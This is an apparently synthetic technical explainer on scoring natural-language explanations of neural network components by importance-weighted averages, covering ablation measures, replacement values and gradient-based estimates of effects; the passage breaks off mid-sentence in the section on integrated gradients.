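# Scoring natural-language explanations of neural network components by their causal importance

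## What an explanation score measures and why weight it

In automated interpretability, a language model writes a short description, in ordinary words, of what each internal part of another neural network does. A test then scores how well each description fits. Since a language model has hundreds of thousands of parts or more, researchers mostly report the average score. That average usually counts every part equally, however much the network depends on it. An importance-weighted score counts each part in proportion to its causal effect on the network's behaviour.

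### Neurons, features and descriptions

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token, every neuron has a numerical value called its activation. To find out what a neuron is for, a researcher can collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common.

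Often they have little in common. Many neurons are active on several unrelated things, and the usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share. The sparse autoencoder is an attempt to undo the sharing. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations as a sum of many directions, with only a few of them in use at any one token. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, write the rebuilt activation for input x as

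b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction present. A direction together with its amount is a feature, and the hope is that one feature stands for one concept. A transcoder works in much the same way, except that it learns to reproduce a layer's output from the layer's input. Neurons, features and even single parameters can all receive descriptions, and "component" covers all of them.

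### Explain, simulate, score

In May 2023, OpenAI published the scoring procedure that has since become standard. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each neuron, an explainer model is given some texts and the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron is active on. A simulator model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation at each token of some evaluation text, without seeing the real activations. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the description was no help.

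The choice of texts matters both for generating an explanation and for scoring it. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, recount that the explainer did better with the texts that most activated a neuron than with random ones, so the OpenAI team ran 50,000 texts through the network and gave the explainer the top 20. For scoring, most neurons are inactive most of the time, and a random sample of text may contain very little of what the explanation describes. The team therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top and random texts.

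Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reported that a little over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8, and said most of these neurons were not very interesting. A later audit, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), found that even the best-scoring 0.6% of explanations were far from faithful.

A correlation of this kind is an activation score, which measures how well a description predicts when a component is active. It doesn't measure how the component affects the rest of the network. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The network might use this neuron to capitalise the next word or to count sentences, and the description "active on full stops" would score equally well either way. It would also score equally well if nothing later in the network used the neuron, which is the case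 that matters most for averaging.

### The plain mean and the weighted mean

Recent papers still average component scores with equal weight. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) scores 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features on how well their descriptions separate four active passages from four inactive ones, and reports the mean. *ScopeSAE* (2026) draws 100 features uniformly at random, has GPT-4o rate each one, and reports the mean. Even this practice can include a little weighting. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters examined 30 random features per autoencoder after excluding "dead" features, which were never active in 100,000 inputs. Excluding these features amounts to giving them an importance weight of zero, while every other feature gets a weight of one, however little it does.

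Some components do very little. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set parameters of four small language models to zero, one at a time, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In every model, the effects spanned about four orders of magnitude. A plain mean of explanation scores would weight a parameter at the bottom of that range the same as one that matters thousands of times more.

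The alternative is a weighted average:

S = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here sₖ is the score of the description of component k, and wₖ is the component's importance weight. The natural way to get the weights is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with a fixed or sampled value and measuring what changes. In a language model, this is usually the change in loss, the average negative log probability that the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, the loss is in nats, and a rise of 0.030 nats means that the geometric mean of the model's probability for the correct token fell by about 3%.

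Take three neurons:

| Neuron | Score s | Loss added by ablation, w (nats) | Share of total weight | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.001 | 3% | 0.0009 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.002 | 6% | 0.0016 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.030 | 91% | 0.0060 |
| Sum | 1.9 | 0.033 | 100% | 0.0085 |

The plain mean is 1.9 / 3, or 0.63. The weighted mean is 0.0085 / 0.033, or 0.26. Both are correct averages of the same scores, but someone who read 0.63 as "we understand these neurons fairly well" would be wrong about the only neuron with much causal effect on the network.

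The weighted mean minus the plain mean equals the covariance of weights and scores, divided by the average weight. If importance and score are uncorrelated, the two means are equal, and the extra work of ablation doesn't change the result. The weighted mean is lower when the important components are the badly described ones, as in the table, and higher when they are the well-described ones.

The evidence from real networks is mixed. Zhang and Wang sort features by "dominance", a feature's share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. In dictionaries of 4,000 to 128,000 features, the ten most frequently active features alone had a median share of 7.8%, and in some dictionaries more than 30%. The dominant features were also systematically harder to interpret, and Zhang and Wang therefore argue that the quality of these features should count for more. This weighting is similar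 to the formula above, but share of activation doesn't measure causal effect. A feature can have a large activation and still not affect the output if later layers don't use it.

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports the opposite pattern with a weight that is closer to causal. Crowdworkers rated the 30 features with the largest estimated effect on a given task as more interpretable than random features. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results lean the same way. In their two sparse models (whose training had forced nearly all parameters to zero), about a quarter of the high-impact parameters had a description that held up on fresh text, against 15% and 10% of all nonzero parameters. Some of that difference may come from the measurement, because a parameter with almost no effect gives the explainer almost no evidence to use. However, in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*,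 Wang and colleagues selected the features that most changed the next-token probabilities when amplified. Among those features, the correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering the model disappeared, and sometimes turned negative.

These studies define importance differently, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they do show that nobody can tell from a plain mean which way, or how far, weighting by importance would move it.

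### Three things that go by "importance"

The formula above weights components against each other. Two other practices have similar names and do different jobs.

Some methods weight the inputs within a single component. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, tests each description on ten random sequences, two on which the feature is most active, and two "importance weighted" sequences sampled in proportion to the feature's activation. *Beyond Top Activations* uses importance sampling to pick the most informative inputs to show to human raters. Both choices affect how well sₖ is estimated, but not how much component k counts in the average.

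The choice of inputs can still matter for causal reasons. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) set neurons in image classifiers to zero and measured the change in loss and accuracy separately for inputs at different activation levels. The effect was spread quite evenly over all inputs. A description that fits only a neuron's highest activations can therefore score well while missing most of what the neuron does.

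The other practice is building the causal effect into the score itself. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's descriptions are small programs that return true or false at each token. To score one, they remove a parameter everywhere, then put it back only at the tokens where the program returns true, and see how much of the lost performance returns:

recovery = 1 − (loss with partial restoration − original loss) / (loss with full removal − original loss)

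One parameter in a model of Python code got the description "the token is *import* or *from*". Restoring the parameter only at those tokens recovered 100% of the effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered none. OpenAI's "ablation scoring" is also a substitution score. It replaces the real activations in the network with the ones the simulator predicts. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) goes further by describing features by their effect on the output. One example feature makes the model produce words related to reputation, although no simple description fits its inputs.

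A causal score still needs importance weights because recovery is a fraction of the component's own effect. Two parameters with effects of 0.001 and 0.00001 nats both get a recovery of 1 if their descriptions pick out the right tokens, and a plain mean then counts them equally. For the smallest effects, the fraction is mostly noise divided by noise, so a useless description can score well by accident. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim address this by also breaking down their pass rates by size of effect. A weighted average would summarize the same information in one number.

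### When the plain mean is the right number

The plain mean over a fixed set of components is usually the better choice for comparing how well two explainers write descriptions. Each component then serves as a test item for the explainer's skill. OpenAI used averages this way to show that scores rise with the capability of the explainer model. How much GPT-2 depends on a given neuron is irrelevant to that comparison.

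Noise is another reason to prefer a plain mean when comparing explainers. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that mean scores stayed stable across most changes to the scoring pipeline, but the scores of individual features did not, and features that ranked high under one paraphrase often ranked lower under another. A plain mean over many features averages out these swings, but a weighted mean may not if a few features carry most of the weight. In the three-neuron example, neuron C has 91% of the weight. If a reworded prompt moved C's score from 0.2 to 0.4, the weighted mean would rise from 0.26 to 0.44, while the plain mean would rise only from 0.63 to 0.70.

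The plain mean score is misleading when used as a measure of how much of a network people understand. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (2025) tested such a claim directly. It took a transcoder for one layer of a Pythia language model and replaced the features' real activations with predictions made from their descriptions. When all the features were replaced, the loss was as high as that of an early version of the model that had seen only 10–15% of its training text. Deleting the layer's output raised the loss by about as much. Higher-scoring descriptions did predict activations more accurately, but the scores gave no indication of how much of the layer's work the descriptions had captured.

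Causal weights bring the average closer to that quantity, but they share the flaws of the measure of behaviour used to compute them. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue between interpretability researchers, one participant objects to measuring explanations by the share of performance they explain. Against a baseline that replaces a component's output with its average, GPT-2, a small and old model, already gets most of the way to GPT-4. An explanation could therefore account for a very high percentage of performance and still leave out everything that makes the stronger model worth worrying about. The participant sets the threshold at about 99%. Another participant doubts that anyone needs so much, arguing that the safety-relevant differences between models come from a few crucial places where one model gets it right and the other doesn't. If so, effects should be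 measured on those cases rather than on average text, and the choice of behaviour matters at least as much as the choice of formula.

### Circularity

Whatever behaviour the weights measure, the measurement must not depend on the descriptions being scored. If a researcher ablates each neuron only at the tokens where its description predicts activity, a bad description will miss most of the tokens where its neuron matters. The neuron's measured effect then shrinks, and the description's bad score counts for less. In the three-neuron example, if each description catches a share of its neuron's effect equal to its score, the weights become 0.0009, 0.0016 and 0.0060. The weighted mean rises from 0.26 to 0.39, though no description has improved. The worst descriptions lose the largest share of their weight, because they miss the largest share of their neurons' effects. Ablating every neuron on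 the same inputs, whatever its description predicts, prevents this error, although the choice of units and data can introduce others.

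## Choosing the behaviour, the inputs and the replacement value

"The contribution of a component" has no value until a researcher has made three choices: which change in the output to measure, on which inputs, and what to put in the component's place. All three appear in the definition that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use as the ground truth for testing faster estimates. The contribution of a component n is c(n) = |I(n)|, where

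I(n) = E[ L(M(x | do(n ← n(x′)))) − L(M(x)) ]

Here M(x) is the model's output on the input x, and L is the output measure, which turns that output into a number, such as the loss. do(n ← n(x′)) means running the model on x while replacing component n's activation with the value it has on a reference input x′. E is an average over pairs of x and x′. Taken literally, the definition excludes replacement values that never occur on a real input, which often include zero and the mean, but it extends easily to any fixed or random value.

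### The output measure

The change in loss, which gave the weights in the three-neuron example, depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole output distribution before and after the ablation:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(t) log( p(t) / q(t) )

where p is the original distribution, q is the distribution after ablation, and the sum runs over all possible next tokens t. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise.

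The logit difference suits tasks with one right answer and one obvious wrong one. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. In the indirect object identification task (IOI), GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The logit difference is the logit of "John" minus the logit of "Mary", and a component matters if ablating it shrinks this difference. Kramár and colleagues warn that the result depends on which wrong answer the researcher picks, and that this choice may not be meaningful when several completions are plausible.

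Accuracy is a cruder measure than log probability. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When a model gets nearly everything right, removing a head can reduce the model's confidence without changing its top answer, so log probability can detect an effect that accuracy misses.

Loss changes have a sign, so they can cancel across inputs. Suppose a component raises the model's probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%, and the only alternative is "no". Ablating it adds log(0.6/0.5) = 0.18 nats of loss whenever "yes" is right, and removes log(0.5/0.4) = 0.22 nats whenever "no" is right. The average depends on how often "yes" is right:

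| "Yes" is right | Average change in loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | +0.020 | 0.020 |
| 55% of the time | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| 50% of the time | −0.020 | 0.020 |

The component does the same thing in every row, but its effect on the loss depends on the real frequency. It lowers the loss at 60%, makes no difference at 55%, and raises the loss at 50%. The KL divergence stays the same because it only compares the model's predictions with and without the component. The two measures agree at 60% because the model's probabilities match the real frequencies there.

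Negative values work poorly as importance weights because a good description of a harmful component would lower the weighted mean, and the weights could sum to zero. The definition by Kramár and colleagues takes the absolute value of the average, which removes the sign but doesn't stop positive and negative effects from cancelling, so the component in the 55% row still gets a weight of zero. Taking the absolute value on each input before averaging prevents this cancellation but gives about 0.20 nats in every row, ten times the KL divergence.

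The two measures give different weights because, for small changes, the absolute change in loss grows in proportion to the shift in the logits, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that shift. A component that shifts the logits twice as far as another gets about twice the weight under the change in loss and about four times the weight under the KL divergence. The ranking may be the same, but the KL divergence puts more of the total weight on the components with the largest effects.

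### Having an effect and being useful

Trained networks contain parts that change the output without improving it. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) rewrites a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. It scores each connection for "effectiveness", an estimate of the KL divergence that removing it would cause. For a sample of connections, it also measures "helpfulness", the average rise in loss after removal.

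One fairly strong connection runs from the token "IN" to the token "utions". In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so whenever this connection changes the output, it makes the prediction worse. Turner and colleagues attribute such connections to interference, a side effect of passing many connections through a channel with few dimensions.

Of the 7,765 sampled connections, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness and 12.7% were dead. About 40% had a negative average, though many of these were too close to zero for the sign to be certain. The negative values summed to only about 8% of the positive ones. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, while helpful and harmful connections were mixed at moderate effectiveness. In this network, switching from KL divergence to signed loss would therefore mostly change the weights in the middle of the range. The model is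 tiny, and larger ones might differ.

If the weighted score is meant to summarise how much of the network's skill people can explain, the loss is the right measure, and a harmful component should show up as harmful. If the score is meant to summarise how much of the network's behaviour people can explain, a harmful component counts too, because nobody can predict the network without knowing about it.

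KL divergence also has practical advantages. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that it uses the model's full distribution at every token, while the loss uses only the observed token and so needs many more inputs. Turner and colleagues used a billion tokens for their helpfulness estimates, because a single connection typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others. Li and Janson also point out that removing parts of a network can lower its loss on a narrow task, because the whole network may sacrifice some performance on that task to do better on others. KL divergence can't be negative, so removing those parts never counts as an improvement.

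The main drawback of KL divergence is that it counts noise as behaviour. Components of a randomly initialised network can have sizeable effects on its output, even though the network has learned nothing worth explaining. KL divergence is still a reasonable default for importance weights, with the signed change in loss reported beside it.

### The inputs

Averaging over ordinary text can hide a component's large effect on a few inputs. Suppose the three-neuron example has a fourth neuron, D, and ablating D adds 5 nats of loss on one input in 10,000 and nothing on the others. Its average effect is 0.0005 nats, half that of neuron A, and it gets 1.5% of the total weight. But on the rare input, ablating D reduces the probability of the correct token by a factor of about 150, for instance from 90% to 0.6%.

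Suppose D's description is worthless and scores 0. If the researcher measures the neurons' effects on average text, the weighted mean falls only from 0.26 to 0.25. If the researcher measures them only on the rare inputs, and the other three neurons have their usual effects there, D gets 99% of the weight and the weighted mean is 0.002. The lower score is the relevant one if the rare inputs are those where a model decides whether to help with something dangerous.

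Random sampling makes this worse, because a sample of 1,000 inputs has a 90% chance of containing no such case, and D's estimated weight is then zero. If the sample contains one, the estimate is 0.005 nats, which is ten times too high. Collecting the rare inputs deliberately and measuring them separately avoids both errors. A researcher who wants an overall average can multiply each group's effect by how often that group occurs and add the results.

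Kramár and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. Some components had a real effect on only one prompt in a set, for example because they responded to a particular name, so averaging over the set gave them low scores. Those low scores are appropriate for measuring importance on general text, but not for measuring importance to behaviour involving that name.

Keeping the effects separate for each input postpones the decision about which inputs to average over. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a method for splitting a network's parameters into simpler parts, defines causal importance input by input. A part is unimportant on a given input to the extent that ablating it, fully or partly, leaves the output unchanged. A table of components by inputs takes more storage than one number per component, but anyone can later average it over whichever inputs they care about.

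#### Positions within a text

A component can be active at many tokens of the same input. Kramár and colleagues treat a neuron at each token position as a separate node, which gives 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. But a description usually covers the neuron at every position, so its importance weight should come from ablating the neuron at all of them and averaging the change in output over all tokens.

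Many studies of sparse-autoencoder features instead measure each feature at the single token where it is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that the autoencoder then determines where its own features are measured. He trained six autoencoders from the same starting parameters, changing one training setting in each, so that a given feature meant the same thing in all of them. For any two autoencoders trained on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 13.9% of features were most active at the same token in both. That is about four times the rate expected by chance, but far too low for a fair comparison.

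When effects were measured at these different tokens, the importance of particular features appeared to differ between autoencoders, and this difference accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the effects. At shared tokens, that share was indistinguishable from zero. In a second model, Gemma 3 1B, using shared tokens reduced it from 11.9% to 2.4%. More evaluation text made the choice of token less consistent across autoencoders, because there were more tokens to choose from.

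Measuring at the peak also ignores how often a feature is active. A feature that changes the output by 0.1 nats once in a million tokens would get the same weight as one that does so once in a hundred.

### The replacement value

The common options are:

- **Zero.** This is simple, but as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component. It makes more sense for sparse-autoencoder features, which are at zero on most tokens anyway.
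- **The mean** of the component's activations over a set of inputs.
- **A resampled activation**, taken from another input chosen at random.
- **A counterfactual activation**, taken from an edited copy of the same input. For IOI, the copy is the same sentence with different names.
- **The optimal constant**, which Li and Janson propose.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement value can damage the output. It can deprive later layers of the information that the component carried about the input (deletion), or it can give them false information (spoofing). A spoofing replacement may make the model respond as if it had seen a different input, or it may contradict the other activations and produce a combination that never arose in training. Only the damage from deletion measures what the component was contributing.

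They illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and relies on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the classifier can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the component instead has the activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong answer a probability of 100%, and its loss is infinite. Resampling can cause this even though the resampled activation is a normal one.

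Optimal ablation replaces the component's activation with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = argminₐ E[ ℒ( M(x | do(n ← a)), M(x) ) ]

Here ℒ measures how far the ablated output is from the original output; for language models, it is the KL divergence. The component's effect is the value of this expectation at a*. Because a* has no closed form, Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

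Zero, the mean, a randomly resampled activation and the optimal constant are all independent of the current input, so each deletes everything the component conveyed about it. If one of them does more damage than another, the extra damage must therefore come from spoofing. The optimal constant does no more damage than any other replacement that carries no information about the input, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage done by constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

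Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers that contain the neurons) of GPT-2 small, using IOI:

| Replacement | Mean effect | Optimal effect as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampled | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
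| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was about a ninth of the effect under zero ablation. On Li and Janson's account, spoofing caused nearly all of the zero-ablation effect for that component.

Optimal ablation gives the lowest values by construction, so the low values in the "optimal" row don't show on their own that it is the better method. The last column is stronger evidence. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods, because an edited copy of a sentence produces few contradictory activations, and optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to it. However, the two methods can differ greatly in the size of the effects they measure. The median component had nearly the same effect under both, but the mean effect was more than eight times higher under counterfactual ablation, so some components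 must have had far larger effects under it. Those components would dominate an average weighted by effect.

Counterfactual ablation is also narrower, because it tests only the information that the edit changes. Swapping the names leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a component that carries only grammatical information would show no effect. Someone also has to design suitable edits, which is feasible for IOI but hardly feasible for general text.

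Optimal ablation also has weaknesses, which Li and Janson acknowledge. A component that always conveys precise information may have no neutral value. The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, which would make the component look less important than it is. And a constant fitted on the same inputs used for measurement will look slightly better than it should. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Li and Janson fitted the replacement on 60% of the prompts and measured on the other 40%. The same precaution makes sense for importance weights.

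#### How much the choice changes the weights

A replacement value distorts the weighted mean if it inflates some effects by a larger factor than others. A factor common to every effect cancels. Suppose zero ablation adds 0.010 nats of spoofing to neuron A's measured effect and nothing to B's or C's. A's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.011, and the weighted mean of the three neurons' scores rises from 0.26 to 0.41. Because A has a good description, the ablation error makes the network look better understood than it is.

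No easily computed replacement value is best for every model. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) ablated random groups of attention neurons in four models. One of their methods was "peak ablation", which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. With half of the neurons in Mistral 7B ablated, the loss rose from 1.89 to 2.35 with peak values, 2.43 with means, 2.49 with zeros, and between 4.52 and 5.88 with resampled activations. In an image model, the differences between peak, mean and zero were not statistically significant. In RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, resampling from random tokens did the least damage when 90% of the neurons were ablated. These experiments ablated thousands of neurons together, so they don't directly measure the effect of any single one, but they suggest that random resampling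 often adds a lot of damage of its own.

Mean ablation is a sensible compromise when fitting a constant for every component would take too much compute. Li and Janson show that the mean is the optimal constant if the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the measure is squared distance. Neither condition holds exactly in a language model, and the mean is a poor approximation to the optimal constant where the response is strongly nonlinear.

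### Total and direct effects

A component can affect a transformer's output directly or through later components. Each layer adds its result to a running sum, and the model computes its logits from the final sum. The direct effect is the change that reaches the logits through this sum alone, with all later components held at their original activations. The indirect effect arises when later components take the changed sum as input and produce different results. The total effect, which ordinary ablation measures, combines the two.

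A component's direct and indirect effects can have opposite signs. If removing a component directly adds 0.05 nats of loss and the response of later components subtracts 0.04, the total effect is 0.01, and the direct effect is five times the total. Among the neurons whose importance the basic gradient estimate missed most badly, Kramár and colleagues found one with a direct effect 5.35 times its total effect and another with a direct effect 12.2 times its total.

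Direct effects take little compute to calculate for all components together, but they make poor importance weights for a whole network. A component that only supplies information to later components has no direct effect, however much they depend on it. When the measure is the prediction after a prompt's last token, nothing the network computes at earlier tokens has a direct effect. The total effect includes these indirect contributions, so it is the better basis for a weight.

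A small total effect doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because other components may compensate for its loss. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses this in an idealised network. If several components carry the same information, deleting one from the parameters can leave the output unchanged, while overwriting its activation with one from another input has a clear effect. The two experiments measure different quantities, so more data won't remove the difference between their results.

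The direction of the experiment also matters. Kramár and colleagues start from the normal run and overwrite one component, which tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The reverse procedure, called denoising, runs the model on the reference input and inserts one component's activation from the normal run to test whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour.

### What to report

Small details of the code can greatly change the importance weights. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* compared two ways of setting an attention head to zero, either of which could be reported as "we zero-ablated each head". An attention layer computes its heads separately and then mixes their outputs with a matrix. Zeroing a head's slots before the mixing removes that head, while zeroing the same slots afterwards removes a little of every head. On a copying task, the effects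 from the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and none of the five most important heads in one version were in the top five in the other.

Noël surveyed five published papers that ablate single features, and none stated the token position at which it measured the effect. He also found that either excluding special tokens, such as the marker at the start of a text, or dividing each effect by the size of the change to the activations could reverse the result of a comparison on the same data.

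For someone else to reproduce a set of importance weights, a report has to state:

- the output measure, the order of the two distributions if it is a KL divergence, and whether any absolute value comes before or after averaging;
- the text or prompts, how many tokens they contain, and how the researcher sampled them;
- the token positions ablated and the positions at which the output is measured, including the treatment of special tokens;
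- the replacement value and the data behind it (Li and Janson, for instance, average over 20,000 samples separately for each token position, and leave the starting token alone because it is the same in every text);
- the exact point in the network where the replacement happens;
- whether the effect is total or direct, and whether the experiment removes the component from a normal run or restores it to a damaged one;
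- any division by the size of the intervention.

Two further checks show how far the weights depend on these choices. The first is to recompute the weights on fresh inputs. In the attention-head study, with the correct ablation and log probability as the measure, the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). The second is to repeat the measurement with a different replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, runs its main experiments with both zero and mean ablation. For an importance-weighted score, the figure to publish from each check is the change in the weighted mean, because two sets of weights can rank the components almost identically and still give different means.

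## Estimating the effects of many components

Measuring effects exactly takes one extra run of the network per component and input, because each run measures the effect of only one ablation. Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 neurons. Ablating each neuron separately on 1,000 texts of 1,024 tokens would take about 459 million runs and process about 470 billion tokens.

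Features can take less work to test because most are inactive on any given text. Researchers can skip the inactive ones if the replacement value is zero, since ablating them then changes nothing. Even so, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, needed more than 4,000 runs per prompt to test a transcoder's active features one at a time, which took about 200 hours on one GPU for 2,000 prompts. Researchers therefore usually estimate all the effects from gradients and use exact ablation only to measure the largest effects and check the estimates.

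### The first-order estimate

The gradient ∂L/∂n is the rate at which the output measure L changes as component n's activation changes. If the actual activation is a and the replacement value is r, a first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

L(r) ≈ L(a) + (r − a) · ∂L/∂n

so the estimated effect of the ablation is

Î(n) = (r − a) · ∂L/∂n

with the gradient taken at a. Researchers call this attribution patching, or AtP. It is fast because a single backward pass, which applies the chain rule from the output back towards the input, gives the gradients for all components at once. Kramár and colleagues count two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of inputs. One of the forward passes only supplies the replacement values, so a fixed value such as the mean makes it unnecessary. A backward pass takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes, so for the 1,000 texts above, the estimates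 cost about as much as 3,000 runs instead of 459 million.

The estimated effect of ablating a component at every token is the sum of (r − a) · ∂L/∂n over the tokens. The multiplication has to come before any averaging. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on half of the tokens, where the gradient is 0.1, and 0 on the other half, where the gradient is −0.1. The average of activation times gradient is 0.05, but the average activation times the average gradient is zero. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that, in general, the attribution of an ablation is a mean-activation term plus a covariance, which can be positive or negative.

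Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, use activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of zero ablation, but take each neuron's highest score at any token instead of summing over tokens. This suits their search for neurons that matter somewhere in a prompt, but it doesn't estimate the effect of ablating the neuron at every token, which an importance weight should measure.

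#### KL divergence

The first-order formula doesn't work for KL divergence. The divergence is at its minimum when the component has its real activation, so its gradient at that point is zero. Attribution patching would therefore give every component an effect of zero. The second-order term of the expansion gives a usable estimate:

KL ≈ ½ (r − a)² · E[ (∂ log p(t)/∂n)² ]

The expectation is over tokens t drawn from the model's predictions, so a researcher can estimate it by sampling a next token and running the backward pass from that token's log probability. If the ablation covers several tokens, the researcher has to sum the products (r − a) · ∂ log p(t)/∂n before squaring. In the earlier example of a component that raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 60%, the approximation gives 0.0197 nats, and the exact value is 0.0201.

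### Where a straight line goes wrong

Attribution patching assumes that the output changes at a constant rate from a to r. Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two earlier tokens. Its weight on the first is f(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), where a is the first token's attention score minus the second's. Let a be 6 and the replacement value r be 0, and let the output measure equal the attention weight.

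The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, so the exact effect is −0.498. But the function is almost flat at 6, with a slope of 0.0025, so the estimate is (0 − 6) × 0.0025 = −0.015, which is 3% of the exact effect.

| Method | Size of effect |
|---|---|
| Exact ablation | 0.498 |
| Gradient at the actual activation (6) | 0.015 |
| Gradient at the replacement value (0) | 1.500 |
| Average gradient at the ends of ten steps from 0 to 6 | 0.423 |
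| Average gradient at the midpoints of the same ten steps | 0.498 |

The third row, the estimate for denoising (the reverse experiment), is three times too high. The gradient has to come from the run where the intervention takes place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, takes the gradient on the corrupted input because it estimates the effect of inserting normal activations into the corrupted run.

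Errors like this can defeat the purpose of weighting. If neuron C in the three-neuron example saturates in the same way, its weight drops from 0.030 to 0.0009. The weighted mean then rises from 0.26 to 0.69, above the plain mean of 0.63, because the estimate misses the only neuron with a large effect.

In real networks, the estimates can be far too high or far too low. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27). The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which the paper attributes to estimates about twice as large as the real effects. However, an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which alone would produce a slope of 0.52 if the estimates and the real effects had the same spread. Scatter therefore explains the slope at least as well as a uniform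 overestimate does.

Some scores called "attribution" don't approximate ablation. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that rate answers, scores each component by its direct contribution to the final rating. In one such model, the late MLP blocks scored highest, although replacing their activations had almost no effect. Replacing those of the first MLP block had by far the largest effect. Across six comparisons of 64 components each, the rank correlation between the direct contribution and the exact effect was never above 0.3, and it was negative in three.

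### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the path from r to a. For a single component this is exact, because the integral of the slope is the change in the output:

L(r) − L(a) = (r − a) · ∫₀¹ L′(r + α(a − r)) dα

In practice, researchers average the gradient over a few points. The table shows that both the number of points and their positions within each step matter.

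Ten gradients for one component take far more compute than ablating it once, so the method only saves compute if many components move along the path together. The attributions of a layer's components then add up to the effect of changing the whole layer, a property called completeness, but an individual attribution need not equal the effect of ablating that component alone.

There are several versions for internal neurons, which Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, set side by side:

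- **Conductance** moves the network's input in steps from a reference input to the real one. At each step it multiplies the gradient by the amount the neuron's activation has just changed, and it adds up the products.
- **IG-inputs** moves the input in the same way, but averages the gradients first and multiplies by the neuron's total change. The result is close to conductance if the neuron changes at a steady rate.
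- **IG-activations** leaves the input alone and moves the activations themselves. *Sparse Feature Circuits* introduced this version, and it is the closest to an ablation.

Conductance originally required following the gradient from every input through every neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that this is unnecessary. By the chain rule, the sum over inputs of each input's change times its influence on the neuron is simply the neuron's own change, so conductance reduces to

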